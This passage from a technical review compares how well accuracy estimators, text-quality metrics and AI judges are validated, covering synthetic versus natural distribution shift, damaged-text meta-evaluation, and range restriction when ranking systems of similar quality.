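| SoftmaxCorr | both | 0.96 (2=) | 0.94 (4) | 0.93 (4) | 0.87 (4) |
| Confidence optimal transport | both | 0.95 (4) | 0.89 (5) | 0.96 (2) | 0.81 (7) |
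| Average confidence | confidence | 0.82 (9) | 0.82 (6) | 0.05 (11) | 0.77 (9) |
| Information maximization | both | 0.92 (6=) | 0.82 (7) | 0.84 (5) | 0.81 (8) |
| MaNo | confidence | 0.83 (8) | 0.80 (8) | 0.19 (10) | 0.77 (10) |
| Class transport distance | spread | 0.97 (1) | 0.79 (9) | 0.96 (1) | 0.89 (3) |
| Class entropy | spread | 0.78 (10) | 0.67 (10) | 0.81 (6) | 0.84 (5) |
| Average entropy | confidence | 0.72 (11) | 0.67 (11) | 0.02 (12) | 0.73 (11) |
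| Average energy | confidence | 0.31 (12) | 0.26 (12) | 0.63 (7) | 0.38 (12) |

The Spearman correlation between the methods' rankings under artificial and natural shift is 0.60 for ImageNet and 0.38 for CIFAR-10. ATC and DoC rank higher under natural shift in both collections, and ATC rises from ninth to first on CIFAR-10. Class transport distance, which measures how far the predicted classes are from an even split, drops from first to ninth on ImageNet. The nuclear norm moves by one to three places.

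The ImageNet reversal matters less than the rankings suggest, because the top seven methods on blurred images all have correlations between 0.92 and 0.97. The CIFAR-10 gaps are far too large to dismiss for that reason. But each artificial column uses only one corruption at its highest severity, and other corruptions might give a different order. The choice of natural datasets also matters. Adding ImageNet-A to the average would put SoftmaxCorr first at 0.95, with ATC and DoC at 0.94. For the other four natural datasets, the rank correlation with the order on blurred images ranges from 0.58 for ImageNet-Rendition to 0.85 for ImageNet-Sketch.

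These correlations measure how well a method ranks the models, not how large its errors are. ATC can therefore be the best method for ranking models on ImageNet-Sketch and still estimate DenseNet's accuracy there poorly.

### Overconfidence

A classifier given very noisy images may confidently assign nearly all of them to a few classes. Suppose the classifier from the ten-example calculation has ten classes and labels all ten new images "frog" with 95% confidence. ATC then estimates 100% accuracy and DoC estimates 93%. If the images include one from each class, the true accuracy is 10%. The nuclear norm score is about 0.3, far below the score of 1 for confident predictions spread evenly across the classes.

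The CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation. On noisy images, average confidence was almost uncorrelated with accuracy across models (0.05), while the four methods that combine confidence and spread had correlations of at least 0.84.

*MANO* (2024) traces part of the overconfidence to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, which magnifies errors in large scores. The paper's method, MaNo, switches to a function that magnifies these errors less when the network's predictions seem uncertain.

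MaNo's ranking also depends heavily on the classifiers. In *MANO*, it had a higher average R² than the nuclear norm on ImageNet-C, 0.993 to 0.988, with three related network designs. With Deng and colleagues' five classifiers, the nuclear norm was ahead, 0.981 to 0.814, and led on each of the five. In each paper, the higher-scoring method was one its authors favoured.

ATC and DoC are the only methods in the table that use each model's validation accuracy, which gives them an advantage on mild natural shifts that has little to do with confidence. On ImageNet-V2, where Recht and colleagues found that the order of models barely changed, validation accuracy alone should rank the models well, and ATC and DoC both reached 0.99. Validation accuracy is probably a much worse guide under severe noise. Deng and colleagues also say that these two methods work well when validation and test data are similar.

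If this is right, how badly a shift disrupts the classifiers matters more than whether the shift is artificial. Deng and colleagues' results on Camelyon17, a natural dataset of tissue slides on which models look for tumours, support this. The nuclear norm had a correlation of 0.77 there, against 0.11 for ATC and 0.05 for DoC. The order of the twelve methods on Camelyon17 has a Spearman correlation of 0.77 with their order on the noisy CIFAR-10 images, but −0.06 with their order on the natural CIFAR-10 datasets. Results on the artificial noise would therefore have been a better guide to choosing a method for tissue slides than results on the natural CIFAR-10 datasets.

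### Changes in class balance

If all ten images are in fact frogs, the classifier's predictions are the same as before, but ATC's estimate of 100% is now correct and the low nuclear norm score is misleading. Concentrated predictions can mean that the classifier is failing or that one class has become common, and we can't tell which from the predictions alone.

Class balance often changes in practice. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang and Batista, 2026) gives the examples of diagnoses that vary between places and fraud that changes over time. Even a perfect classifier's nuclear norm score depends on class balance. With ten examples and two classes, the score is 1 for a five-to-five split but 0.89 for a nine-to-one split.

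Deng and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance by making some classes rarer in ImageNet-C. Average confidence and DoC stayed closely related to accuracy at every level of imbalance. The nuclear norm and the other combined methods became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. The two methods based only on spread did poorly throughout.

The same weakness appears on the natural datasets. On ImageNet-A, which has uneven classes, class entropy had a correlation of −0.55 with accuracy and class transport distance −0.21, so both tended to rank the worse models higher. On iWildCam, which has 182 animal classes with uneven frequencies, class entropy had a correlation of −0.42, compared with 0.91 for DoC and 0.88 for the nuclear norm. But imbalance doesn't explain every drop. Class transport distance had a correlation of only 0.51 on ImageNet-V2,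 perhaps because most models' predictions there are spread fairly evenly across classes, which makes the models hard to tell apart.

Average confidence can be less safe than other methods when the mix of predicted classes changes. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that it was more sensitive to such changes than a method that compares predictions with the class frequencies in the training data. That comparison helps if the true class frequencies are still close to those in training.

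Deng and colleagues suggest estimating the new class balance and adjusting for it. Zhang and Batista's method estimates the balance, but it assumes that the inputs within each class look the same as before. Blur and noise break that assumption, so the correction is least dependable when they occur alongside a change in class balance.

### An estimator trained on synthetic shifts

Pham, Huynh and colleagues (2026) present MetaEvaluator in *Learning to Evaluate*. It learns from synthetic shifts how accuracy tends to fall. For images, they used an image-generating model to change lighting, materials, camera effects, backgrounds and context such as weather, and a second model to discard edited images that no longer matched their labels. They also generated database questions for models that translate questions into SQL, a query language.

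MetaEvaluator measures the shift between a model's training data and the new data with three distances, one of them the Fréchet distance. A small neural network estimates accuracy from these distances and a short list of numbers describing the model. For an unfamiliar model, MetaEvaluator adjusts only this list, using the model's known accuracy on labelled synthetic data. It therefore needs a large labelled collection to start from, but no labels for the new data.

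Pham and colleagues tested the method on models and datasets that weren't used to train it. For five image classifiers, its average error was 3.76 percentage points, compared with 16.55 for DoC and 17.49 for ATC. For five SQL models, its average error was 3.66 points, compared with 15.86 for DoC and 17.72 for ATC. The SQL tests included BIRD, a benchmark written by people, so at least some of the test data wasn't generated.

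The results are averages over many pairs of datasets and aren't broken down by type of shift, so they don't show how well the method carries over from synthetic to natural shifts. The comparison also leaves out the nuclear norm. AutoEval, a regression on Fréchet distance, had an error of 11.80 points on images, lower than DoC's, although DoC clearly beat a similar method on natural shifts in Guillory and colleagues' tests. This may be because the 2026 tests contain more shifts that resemble the fitting data, but without separate figures that is a guess.

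Pham and colleagues also tested MetaEvaluator with training data that covered less. Its error rose from 3.06 to 6.84 points when coverage of the synthetic dataset fell to a quarter or less, and to 7.47 when the reference models included fewer than a quarter of the test architectures. Both errors are still below those of ATC and DoC in the main test. MetaEvaluator's average lead is large enough that it could lose some accuracy on natural data and still come out ahead, but the size of that loss has not been measured.

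## Checking text-quality metrics on deliberately damaged text

*Text-quality metrics* are programs that score translations, summaries and written answers. Researchers usually rank these metrics by comparing their scores with human ratings, which are slow and expensive to collect. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) tested whether synthetic data would give the same ranking. They had language models damage good texts to known degrees, then ranked the metrics by how well each detected the damage. This ranking nearly matched the one based on human ratings for questions answered in Czech, but in one summarization test the two were almost unrelated.

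### How researchers usually check a metric

Most metrics compare a system's output with a *reference text*, such as a translation written by a person. (This is different from the reference answer in a meta-evaluation, which here is the human rating.) Four common metrics work as follows:

- BLEU counts shared word sequences.
- chrF does the same with sequences of characters, so a word with the right stem and the wrong ending still earns some credit.
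- BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word's meaning in context as a list of numbers, then compares those numbers.
- COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings of translations to predict how a person would rate a new one.

The usual way to check text-quality metrics is to have people rate many outputs, score the same outputs with each metric, and compute the Spearman correlation between each metric's scores and the ratings. This section calls that correlation the metric's *human correlation*, and a higher one indicates a better metric. WMT, an annual conference on machine translation, has collected such ratings since 2008. Outside translation there are few public collections, most of them only in English, and they need new ratings as systems improve.

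### Six levels of damage

Eigler and colleagues start from the reference texts and need no system outputs or ratings. They give a language model a text and a damage level from 0 to 5, with a description of each level. The table shows the levels for question answering, with an invented example for each. The original answer is "Architect Jan Novák built the stone bridge in 1894."

| Level | Instruction | Example |
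|---|---|---|
| 0 | Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | The stone bridge is the work of the architect Jan Novák, who built it in 1894. |
| 1 | Simplify or drop minor words | Jan Novák built the bridge in 1894. |
| 2 | Leave out a specific detail | Jan Novák built the bridge. |
| 3 | Make a small factual error | Architect Jan Novák built the stone bridge in 1897. |
| 4 | Make a major factual error | Architect Karel Dvořák built the stone bridge in 1894. |
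| 5 | Give a confident, completely wrong answer | Roman soldiers built it to carry water. |

Each metric then scores the damaged texts against the originals. A good metric should give lower scores at higher damage levels, so its quality on damaged text is the Spearman correlation between its scores and the negated damage levels.

The example shows why BLEU does badly on this test. The false answer at level 3 keeps seven of the original's eight pairs of neighbouring words. Only five of the fifteen pairs in the true paraphrase at level 0 occur in the original, so BLEU scores the false answer higher. On Czech questions, the version of BLEU that uses sequences of up to four words correlated with human judgments at 0.34, but with one generator its correlation on damaged text was −0.30. Real systems' wrong answers presumably tend to share fewer words with the reference text than their right answers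 do. The damaged answers lack that pattern, which makes this a case of omitted structure.

### Meta-correlation

To compare the ranking on damaged text with the one based on human ratings, Eigler and colleagues list every metric's human correlation and its correlation on damaged text, then compute the Spearman correlation between the two lists. They call the result the *meta-correlation*:

MC = ρ(r_human, r_damaged)

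Here are four metrics from their results for English–Czech translation, with damage by the model Llama 4 Scout:

| Metric | Human correlation | Rank | Correlation on damaged text | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.392 | 1 | 0.565 | 1 |
| BLEU (up to four words) | 0.253 | 2 | 0.354 | 4 |
| BERTScore (Czech) | 0.236 | 3 | 0.417 | 2 |
| chrF (one setting) | 0.234 | 4 | 0.402 | 3 |

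COMET keeps its rank, BLEU moves two places, and the other two metrics move one each. The squared moves add up to 6, so the meta-correlation is 1 − 6 × 6/(4 × 15) = 0.4. This is low, but COMET is far ahead in both rankings, and the other three metrics' human correlations are within 0.02 of each other.

### Results by task

The full comparison covers seven metrics with four settings each, for a total of 28 entries. The other three metrics are ROUGE and METEOR, which count shared words, and BLEURT, a trained metric like COMET. Three language models damaged the text, each with and without examples in its instructions, which gives six meta-correlations per dataset.

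The table below shows the range of these six values. The third column gives the highest human correlation of any setting. The fourth gives the human correlation one would get by choosing the setting that came first on damaged text, in the worst of the six cases.

| Task | Meta-correlation | Best setting | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in Czech | 0.78 to 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Questions in Slovak | 0.77 to 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
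| English reading comprehension | 0.21 to 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| English news summaries | 0.04 to 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Czech–Ukrainian translation | 0.79 to 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| English–Czech translation | 0.28 to 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| English–Icelandic translation | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.44 |

The method works very well for Czech questions. A version of chrF has the highest correlation with human judgments there, and it ranks first or second on damaged text in all six cases.

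A low meta-correlation doesn't always lead to a bad choice. In English–Czech translation, 22 of the 28 settings have human correlations between 0.20 and 0.26, so small differences determine most of the ranking. The best settings stand out more clearly, and the four with the highest human correlations are always among the top five on damaged text. Eigler and colleagues attribute the low values to the consistently high quality of English–Czech systems, which makes their outputs hard to rank. The same difficulty arises when researchers compare AI judges.

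Tests on damaged text can give misleading rankings of summarization metrics. When either Llama model damaged the summaries, with or without examples, the large version of BLEURT came first, but it ranks only 15th of 28 by correlation with human judgments. BLEURT's developers had trained it partly on artificially damaged sentences, which may have helped it here. But it didn't come first on summaries damaged by Qwen 3.

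The two rankings for summaries may also differ because they reward different qualities. The human ratings come from checking which of the reference summary's individual facts a summary contains, so they reward coverage. The damage levels end with severe invention. The METEOR setting that gives most weight to covering the reference text had the highest human correlation of all, 0.71, while a setting that gives most weight to avoiding extra words had 0.40. Damaged text therefore changes both the test distribution and the reference answer, and a low meta-correlation can't show which change affected the metrics' ranking.

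### The Ukrainian result and the count of 28

Eigler and colleagues point out that the high values for Czech–Ukrainian translation are partly an artefact. ROUGE's standard program discards Cyrillic letters when it splits text into words. All four ROUGE settings therefore fail on Ukrainian, with correlations with human judgments of 0.02 or less, and they also rank last on damaged text.

Entries that are last in both rankings raise a rank correlation without adding information about the other entries. If we add four broken metrics to the four-metric example above, in the same order at the bottom of both lists, the squared moves still add up to 6, but there are now eight entries. The meta-correlation therefore rises from 0.4 to 1 − 6 × 6/(8 × 63), or 0.93. The effect on the real results is smaller. Without the ROUGE settings, the highest Czech–Ukrainian value falls from 0.945 to about 0.91 and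 the lowest from 0.79 to about 0.67.

Eigler and colleagues counted four settings of each of the seven metrics as separate entries to get enough data points for a stable correlation. But settings of one metric often get similar scores, so the 28 entries aren't independent. With 28 independent entries, a Spearman correlation of about 0.38 would be significant at the 5% level, but with seven it would have to reach about 0.79.

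How the metrics are counted can also change the correlations. If each metric counts once, with its four settings averaged, the lowest English–Czech correlation rises from 0.28 to 0.61, and the lowest summarization correlation falls from 0.04 to −0.29. Correlations based on seven entries are imprecise, but changes this large are a reason not to rely heavily on any single mid-range value.

### Is damaged text a reliable proxy?

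Eigler and colleagues conclude that synthetic validation "serves as a reliable proxy for human judgment". The results for Czech and Slovak questions support this. The translation results support a weaker claim, that damaged text can identify a small group of strong metrics even when it misranks the rest. The summarization results don't support it, since the meta-correlation ranges from almost zero to 0.83 depending on which model damaged the text.

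This dependence on the generator is a practical problem because no generator was best on every task. Qwen 3 had the highest values for summaries and English reading comprehension, but did notably worse than the Llama models on translation into Hausa and Zulu. Someone working on a new task wouldn't know which generator to trust. Eigler and colleagues tested five wordings of the damage instructions, and the meta-correlation barely changed, with standard deviations below 0.06. But they ran this test only on the Czech questions, where the method already worked well.

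They acknowledge that a new task or language may still need a small set of human ratings to check the method. Those ratings could also help to choose among the top-ranked metrics, but not to select a metric that the test on damaged text has already ruled out. In the worst summarization case, the highest correlation with human ratings among the top five settings on damaged text is 0.63. That is better than the first-ranked setting's 0.55, but the settings that reach 0.70 or more are outside the top five.

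### The choice of errors

Which metric is most accurate on damaged text also depends on the kind of damage. *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy* (Deviyani and Diaz, 2025) illustrates this with a useless metric that scores a translation by its length. If the damage is a missing word, this metric is always right, because the original is longer than the damaged copy. If the damage is an added word or two swapped words, it is never right. Its accuracy across the three kinds of damage is one third. One version of ROUGE had zero accuracy on swapped words because it ignores word order.

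Deviyani and Diaz damage the outputs of real systems and assume that each original y is better than its damaged copy y′. A metric μ's *local accuracy* is the share of pairs in a given context where it gives the original the higher score:

Accuracy = (number of pairs with μ(y) > μ(y′)) / (number of pairs)

The context might be one translation system or one level of quality.

For translation, Deviyani and Diaz took more than 150,000 outputs from 62 systems and damaged each one in four randomly chosen ways, such as changing a name or adding a "not". The ranking of the metrics varied considerably between systems, and the ranking within a system often differed from the overall ranking. They found the same for metrics that score lists of recommended films. In speech recognition, the ranking hardly changed between speakers. Deviyani and Diaz suggest this is because a recording usually has only one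 correct transcript and because transcript metrics all measure nearly the same thing.

These results show that the ranking of metrics depends on which texts are damaged, but they can't show how the metrics rank on real errors. Deviyani and Diaz say that a good translation system is very unlikely to drop a random word, and that metrics may detect such damage too easily. They also found that metrics were much less accurate on poor translations, where one more error is hard to notice. A metric's accuracy on one system's text therefore depends on both how well it handles that text and how noticeable the added errors are.

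Evidence from summarization suggests that artificial errors can differ a great deal from real ones. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, studied programs that detect factual errors in summaries. Researchers had commonly trained these programs on simple synthetic errors, which didn't reflect the errors that summarizers made on XSum, a collection of very short news summaries. The programs worked better when trained on errors that people had marked in real summaries.

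### Real errors from outdated systems

Human-rated data can also give a misleading ranking if the outputs come from old systems. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine datasets in which people had marked whether each summary was factually consistent with its source article, and divided the summaries by the age of the system that produced them. The oldest systems predate the transformer, and the newest, BART, PEGASUS and T5, were then the state of the art.

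They compared nine error detectors by *balanced accuracy*, the average of a detector's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones. A detector that always gives the same verdict scores 50%. These are the results for summaries of longer news articles, from the CNN/DM collection:

| Detector | Oldest systems | Rank | Newest systems | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3 | 1 | 61.6 | 5 |
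| SummaC-Conv | 78.9 | 2 | 70.3 | 1 |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3 | 3 | 63.3 | 4 |
| ChatGPT, yes or no | 74.3 | 4 | 66.2 | 2 |
| ChatGPT, 1 to 5 | 71.2 | 5 | 55.8 | 7 |
| ChatGPT, 0 to 100 | 71.0 | 6 | 48.0 | 9 |
| DAE | 69.7 | 7 | 59.4 | 6 |
| ChatGPT, with reasoning | 66.7 | 8 | 49.7 | 8 |
| QuestEval | 65.2 | 9 | 63.7 | 3 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 0.40. QAFactEval, which checks a summary by generating and answering questions about it, falls from first to fifth, and QuestEval rises from last to third. The oldest systems made obvious errors, such as repetition. Most detectors did much worse on the subtler errors of newer systems, but QuestEval lost only 1.5 points.

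Summaries from the oldest systems make up about 70% of the CNN/DM test data, so a single overall score mostly measures how well an error detector handles errors that newer systems seldom make. Tang and colleagues found that much of the recent progress in error detection was on those older summaries. Separating the results by system is enough to reveal this problem of narrow coverage, because the test data include some summaries from newer systems.

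The drop in accuracy from old to new systems is clearer than the exact ranking of detectors on the newest summaries. The figures above are based on a separate cut-off for each detector on each dataset and group of systems. When Tang and colleagues gave each detector only one cut-off for all the newest CNN/DM summaries, QuestEval came first with 70.2% and SummaC-Conv fell to fifth with 61.0%. The confidence intervals of the leading detectors overlapped.

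### A synthetic set as the better test

Liu, Nam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluation Under Imperfect Benchmarks and Ratings* that synthetic data can be the more realistic choice. They studied text simplification, or rewriting difficult sentences in plain language, and found two faults in the human-rated datasets that researchers use to test its metrics.

First, many of the outputs are unlike anything a current model would write. In one set, an old system had reduced a sentence about the Associated Press's stylebook to ", the stylebook is updated." A metric can do well on such data by detecting broken grammar, which is of little use for comparing current models.

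The second fault is that the raters disagreed. Liu and colleagues measured this with an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when most of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the texts and close to 0 when it comes from the raters. The correlation was between 0.05 and 0.21 for the three qualities rated in one set and 0.23 for the single rating in another.

Their replacement, *SynthSimpliEval*, has 260 difficult sentences. Sixty come from an existing set, and a language model wrote the other 200. Four Llama 3 models, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, simplified every sentence. The reference answer is the model's size, on the assumption that larger models write better simplifications.

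To check this assumption, three language-technology experts rated 80 simplifications, four for each of 20 sentences. Average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose with model size from 0.37 to 0.58, 0.75 and 0.81. The Spearman correlation between rating and size was 0.76, and the intraclass correlation was 0.67. Besides better sentences, two other factors may also have raised agreement. The experts had a clear rubric, as Liu and colleagues note, and mixing the outputs of a very small model with those of a large one makes differences in quality easier to see.

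On the full set, none of the four existing metrics tracked model size. The Spearman correlation with model size was 0.04 for LENS and −0.26 for SLE, two metrics trained to judge simplifications. It was 0.06 for BERTScore and −0.20 for the improvement in a standard readability formula. Seven language models acting as judges had correlations between 0.40 and 0.63, and their average score had a correlation of 0.68.

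The judges' lead is large, but the comparison favoured them in two ways. Liu and colleagues chose the judges' instructions by testing which ones gave the highest correlation with model size, the same measure they used for the comparison. For the judge Qwen 2.5 72B, asking for reasons before the score raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.63. Even the lower figure is well above those of the older metrics, so this choice doesn't explain the whole gap. The comparison also put LENS at a disadvantage. LENS normally uses a human-written simplification as a reference text, but this set had none, so Liu and colleagues gave it the model's own output instead.

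Model size is also a crude reference answer, because a metric can match it without measuring quality. If larger models wrote longer simplifications, a metric that rewarded length would do well. The readability formula penalises long sentences, so it would do badly even if readers found the longer versions clearer.

SynthSimpliEval represents current outputs better than the old sets, but its labels are weaker than careful human ratings of the same outputs would be. The experts' average rating for the largest model was only 0.05 higher than for the 8-billion-parameter model. The smaller model may well have written the better simplification for many sentences, and a metric that correctly scored it higher on those sentences would be penalised.

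## Comparing AI judges on systems of similar quality

Researchers often test *AI judges*, language models that grade other systems' answers, on systems as unequal as the four models in SynthSimpliEval. They usually have the judge rank the systems and then correlate its ranking with a human one. (Developers also use AI judges to flag harmful replies, which the next section covers.)

The human ranking often comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous systems a question and vote for the better answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into one score per system. The systems in a validation test tend to range from small, outdated models to the best available, and a mediocre judge can put them in roughly the right order. But people mostly use judges to compare systems of similar quality, such as two versions of one model that differ only in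 how they were trained.

### Agreement on close pairs

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, tested eight automatic evaluators against Chatbot Arena. Each evaluator combines a set of prompts, a scoring method and, in most cases, a *reference model* whose answers the judge compares with those of each system. AlpacaEval, for example, has 805 prompts, and a system's score is the percentage on which the judge prefers the system's answer to that of GPT-4 Preview. The length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

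Xu and colleagues calculated Kendall's τ over all pairs of systems, then over only the pairs that the evaluator scored within a certain margin of each other. The table uses a margin of 2 points for most evaluators and 0.5 for MT-bench, to match the improvements recent papers typically report. Ranks are in parentheses.

| Evaluator | τ, all pairs | τ, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 (1) | 0.196 (5) |
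| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 (2) | 0.076 (6) |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 (3) | 0.319 (3) |
| MixEval | 0.808 (4) | 0.384 (1) |
| MT-bench | 0.788 (5) | 0.349 (2) |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 (6) | 0.207 (4) |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.583 (7) | −0.140 (7) |

The eighth evaluator, WildBench, had a τ of 0.824 over all pairs but too few close pairs for this comparison. Length-controlled AlpacaEval's τ of 0.196 means that it ordered about 60% of the close pairs as the voters did, compared with 50% expected by chance. Its τ rose to 0.730 with a margin of 10 points, but few papers report gains that large.

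Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also report in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* that evaluators' agreement with Chatbot Arena declines sharply when systems are of similar quality, even if their overall Spearman correlation is above 0.90. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) compared four AI judges on a test of memory systems, scored out of 10. A gap of 2 points or more nearly always matched the human verdict, but a 1-point gap didn't indicate a real difference.

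### What a narrower spread does by itself

A correlation falls when the systems become more alike, even if the judge makes errors of the same size as before. Let r be the correlation between a judge's scores and the human scores over the full set of systems, and let u be the standard deviation of the human scores in the narrower set divided by that in the full set. The correlation in the narrower set is then

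r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

This is the *range-restriction* formula. With r = 0.95 and u = 0.25, the correlation falls to about 0.61. A judge with r = 0.90 falls to 0.46, and one with r = 0.80 falls to 0.32. The gaps between the judges have widened, but the order is the same. Rearranging the formula shows that this always happens:

r′/√(1 − r′²) = u × r/√(1 − r²)

The expression r/√(1 − r²) rises with r, and narrowing the spread multiplies it by the same factor u for every judge, so the judges' ranking by r stays the same.

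The formula applies to Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. But if the scores are normally distributed, Kendall's τ rises and falls with Pearson's correlation, and the drop from 0.95 to 0.61 corresponds to a drop in τ from about 0.80 to 0.41. The narrower spread alone could therefore explain much of the fall in Xu and colleagues' table.

The formula also assumes that the judge's errors are equally large for weak and strong systems. If they aren't, the ranking of two judges can reverse. Suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 1 over all systems and 0.25 in the top quarter. Judge A's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4 everywhere. Judge B's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for most systems but 0.5 in the top quarter, perhaps because the best answers are too hard for it to assess. B then correlates better with the human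 scores over all systems (0.96 against 0.93 for A), but A correlates better in the top quarter (0.53 against 0.45 for B).

Real judges make errors that vary with the capability of the model being judged. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on executive decisions, found that the judge DeepSeek V4-Pro overrated the best models and underrated the worst. These errors spread out the judge's scores and raised their correlation with the human scores, which would make the judge look better at separating mid-range models than it is.

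The problem is older than AI judges. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) studied how outliers, systems much better or worse than the rest, affect the validation of translation metrics. When they removed two outliers from 22 English–German systems, BLEU's correlation with human scores fell from 0.97 to 0.81, while that of ESIM, a trained metric, fell only from 0.99 to 0.93. Five of their six main metrics fell by about as much as the formula predicts for a u between 0.3 and 0.4. The exception was YiSi-2, which compares a translation with the original sentence instead of a reference text. Its correlation should have fallen from 0.92 to roughly 0.65, but it fell to −0.01, so the original correlation came almost entirely from the outliers. Even so, none of the six metrics overtook another, and YiSi-2 was last both times. In Kazakh–English translation, chrF and BLEU did change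 places. chrF had the higher correlation with the outliers (0.98 to BLEU's 0.95) and the lower one without them (0.77 to 0.91), though only nine systems were left.

*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) extended this work to summarization and introduced the close-pairs method that Xu and colleagues later used. On two datasets, ROUGE had a τ of 0.45 and 0.73 over all pairs of systems, but only 0.08 and 0.0 over pairs within half a point of each other. Half a point is the typical gain in published papers. Deutsch and colleagues caution that there were few such pairs and that the human ratings may not have been precise enough to separate them.

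### Whether the evaluators change places

Xu and colleagues' results appear to show a reordering. Length-controlled AlpacaEval falls from first to fifth, and MixEval rises from fourth to first. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.04.

There are three reasons to doubt it. Each evaluator's own scores determine which pairs count as close, so the seven evaluators faced different pairs, and some may have had harder ones. The margins also mean different things on different scales. For MT-bench, which scores answers out of 10, widening the margin from 0.5 to 2 points raises τ from 0.349 to 0.746, which would put it far ahead of the others. Finally, the results have no confidence intervals, and some look very noisy. MixEval-Hard's τ is −1 for pairs within 0.3 points, meaning it ranked every pair in the wrong order, but −0.25 for pairs within 1 point.

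WildBench allows a better test, because Xu and colleagues published its scores for 21 systems. It has 1,024 prompts and compares each system with three reference models, then averages the three results. We can therefore rank four evaluators, one for each reference model and one for the average. The third column below takes the pairs of systems that each evaluator scored within 2 points of each other and counts how many it put in the right order. The last column does the same for 18 pairs whose Chatbot Arena scores differ by 1 to 20 points, using the same pairs for all four evaluators. Both counts come from the published scores.

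| WildBench reference | τ, all pairs | Own close pairs | Same close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 0.900 | 8 of 11 | 14 of 18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.890 | 3 of 6 | 13 of 18 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.852 | 2 of 7 | 12 of 18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.852 | 3 of 9 | 11 of 18 |

The evaluators rank in the same order on the shared pairs as over all pairs, apart from the tie, although agreement is lower, as the formula predicts. The counts are too small to rule out a reordering, since each evaluator differs from the next by only one pair. Some of the low correlations also rest on little evidence. For example, WildBench's τ of 0.455 on its own close pairs is based on 11 pairs, and reversing one of them would change it by 0.18.

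*The Progress Illusion* therefore gives good evidence that evaluators agree less with people on systems of similar quality, but it doesn't establish that the best evaluator over a wide range of quality is the wrong choice for a narrow one. Gao, Liu and colleagues' design is better suited to that question. They select close pairs by human score, so every evaluator gets the same pairs. They also leave out pairs in which the two systems' confidence intervals on Chatbot Arena overlap, because the votes may not show which system is better.

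### The choice of reference model

The evidence for reordering is stronger when the reference model varies. If the reference beats two systems on every prompt, both score zero and the judge can't separate them, however different they are. A very weak reference causes the same problem because both systems beat it on every prompt.

Xu and colleagues first looked for this effect in human votes rather than AI judgments. They took the ten most common models in 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes and ranked the other systems by their win rate against each one. These rankings had a τ of 0.40 to 0.58 with the official ranking, which uses votes between all the models. GPT-4 Preview, the reference model AlpacaEval uses, was the worst of the ten references overall but the best for ranking systems in the top quarter. Its rank reversed because a strong reference beats weaker systems too often to distinguish them.

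The pattern was less clear with an AI judge. Xu and colleagues reran AlpacaEval on 46 systems with 20 different references, which they grouped into four tiers by Chatbot Arena score. The weakest tier had the lowest average τ over all pairs (0.705) but the highest over pairs with win rates within 2 points of each other (0.136). The second-strongest tier had the highest over all pairs (0.752) but the lowest over these close pairs (−0.006). This further reversal may only mean that the weak references had easier close pairs, because the pairs again differ between references. Strong systems nearly always beat a weak reference, so their win rates bunch near 100%, and two systems within 2 points may be far apart in human ratings.

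*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, with five AI judges and 22 models that each took a turn as the reference. The best references were mostly models of middling strength. All five judges agreed least with the human ranking when the reference was OpenAI's o3, which the judge DeepSeek-V3 ranked strongest. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so comparisons with it on those prompts don't help rank the other models.

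Their results also show that the best judge can depend on the reference model. Of the five judges, GPT-OSS 120B agreed best with the human ranking for 14 of the 22 references and DeepSeek-V3 for the other eight. For example, GPT-OSS 120B led 0.590 to 0.514 with Gemma 3 27B as the reference, while DeepSeek-V3 led 0.571 to 0.524 with Qwen3 235B. The reordering is modest, because five of DeepSeek-V3's eight leads were 0.02 or smaller, a difference of only one or two pairs of systems.

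A poor reference makes it especially hard to compare systems of similar quality. A prompt helps to compare two systems only if they get different verdicts against the reference, which happened on 61% of prompts with the best reference and 45% with o3. If one system wins 55% of these informative prompts, an evaluator needs about 617 of them to detect its lead reliably. That requires roughly 1,000 prompts with the best reference and 1,400 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard contains. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a reference from the middle of the range being compared, so comparing leading models requires a stronger reference than a general leaderboard does. For only two or three systems, they recommend comparing the systems directly.

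### Five judges and nine strong systems

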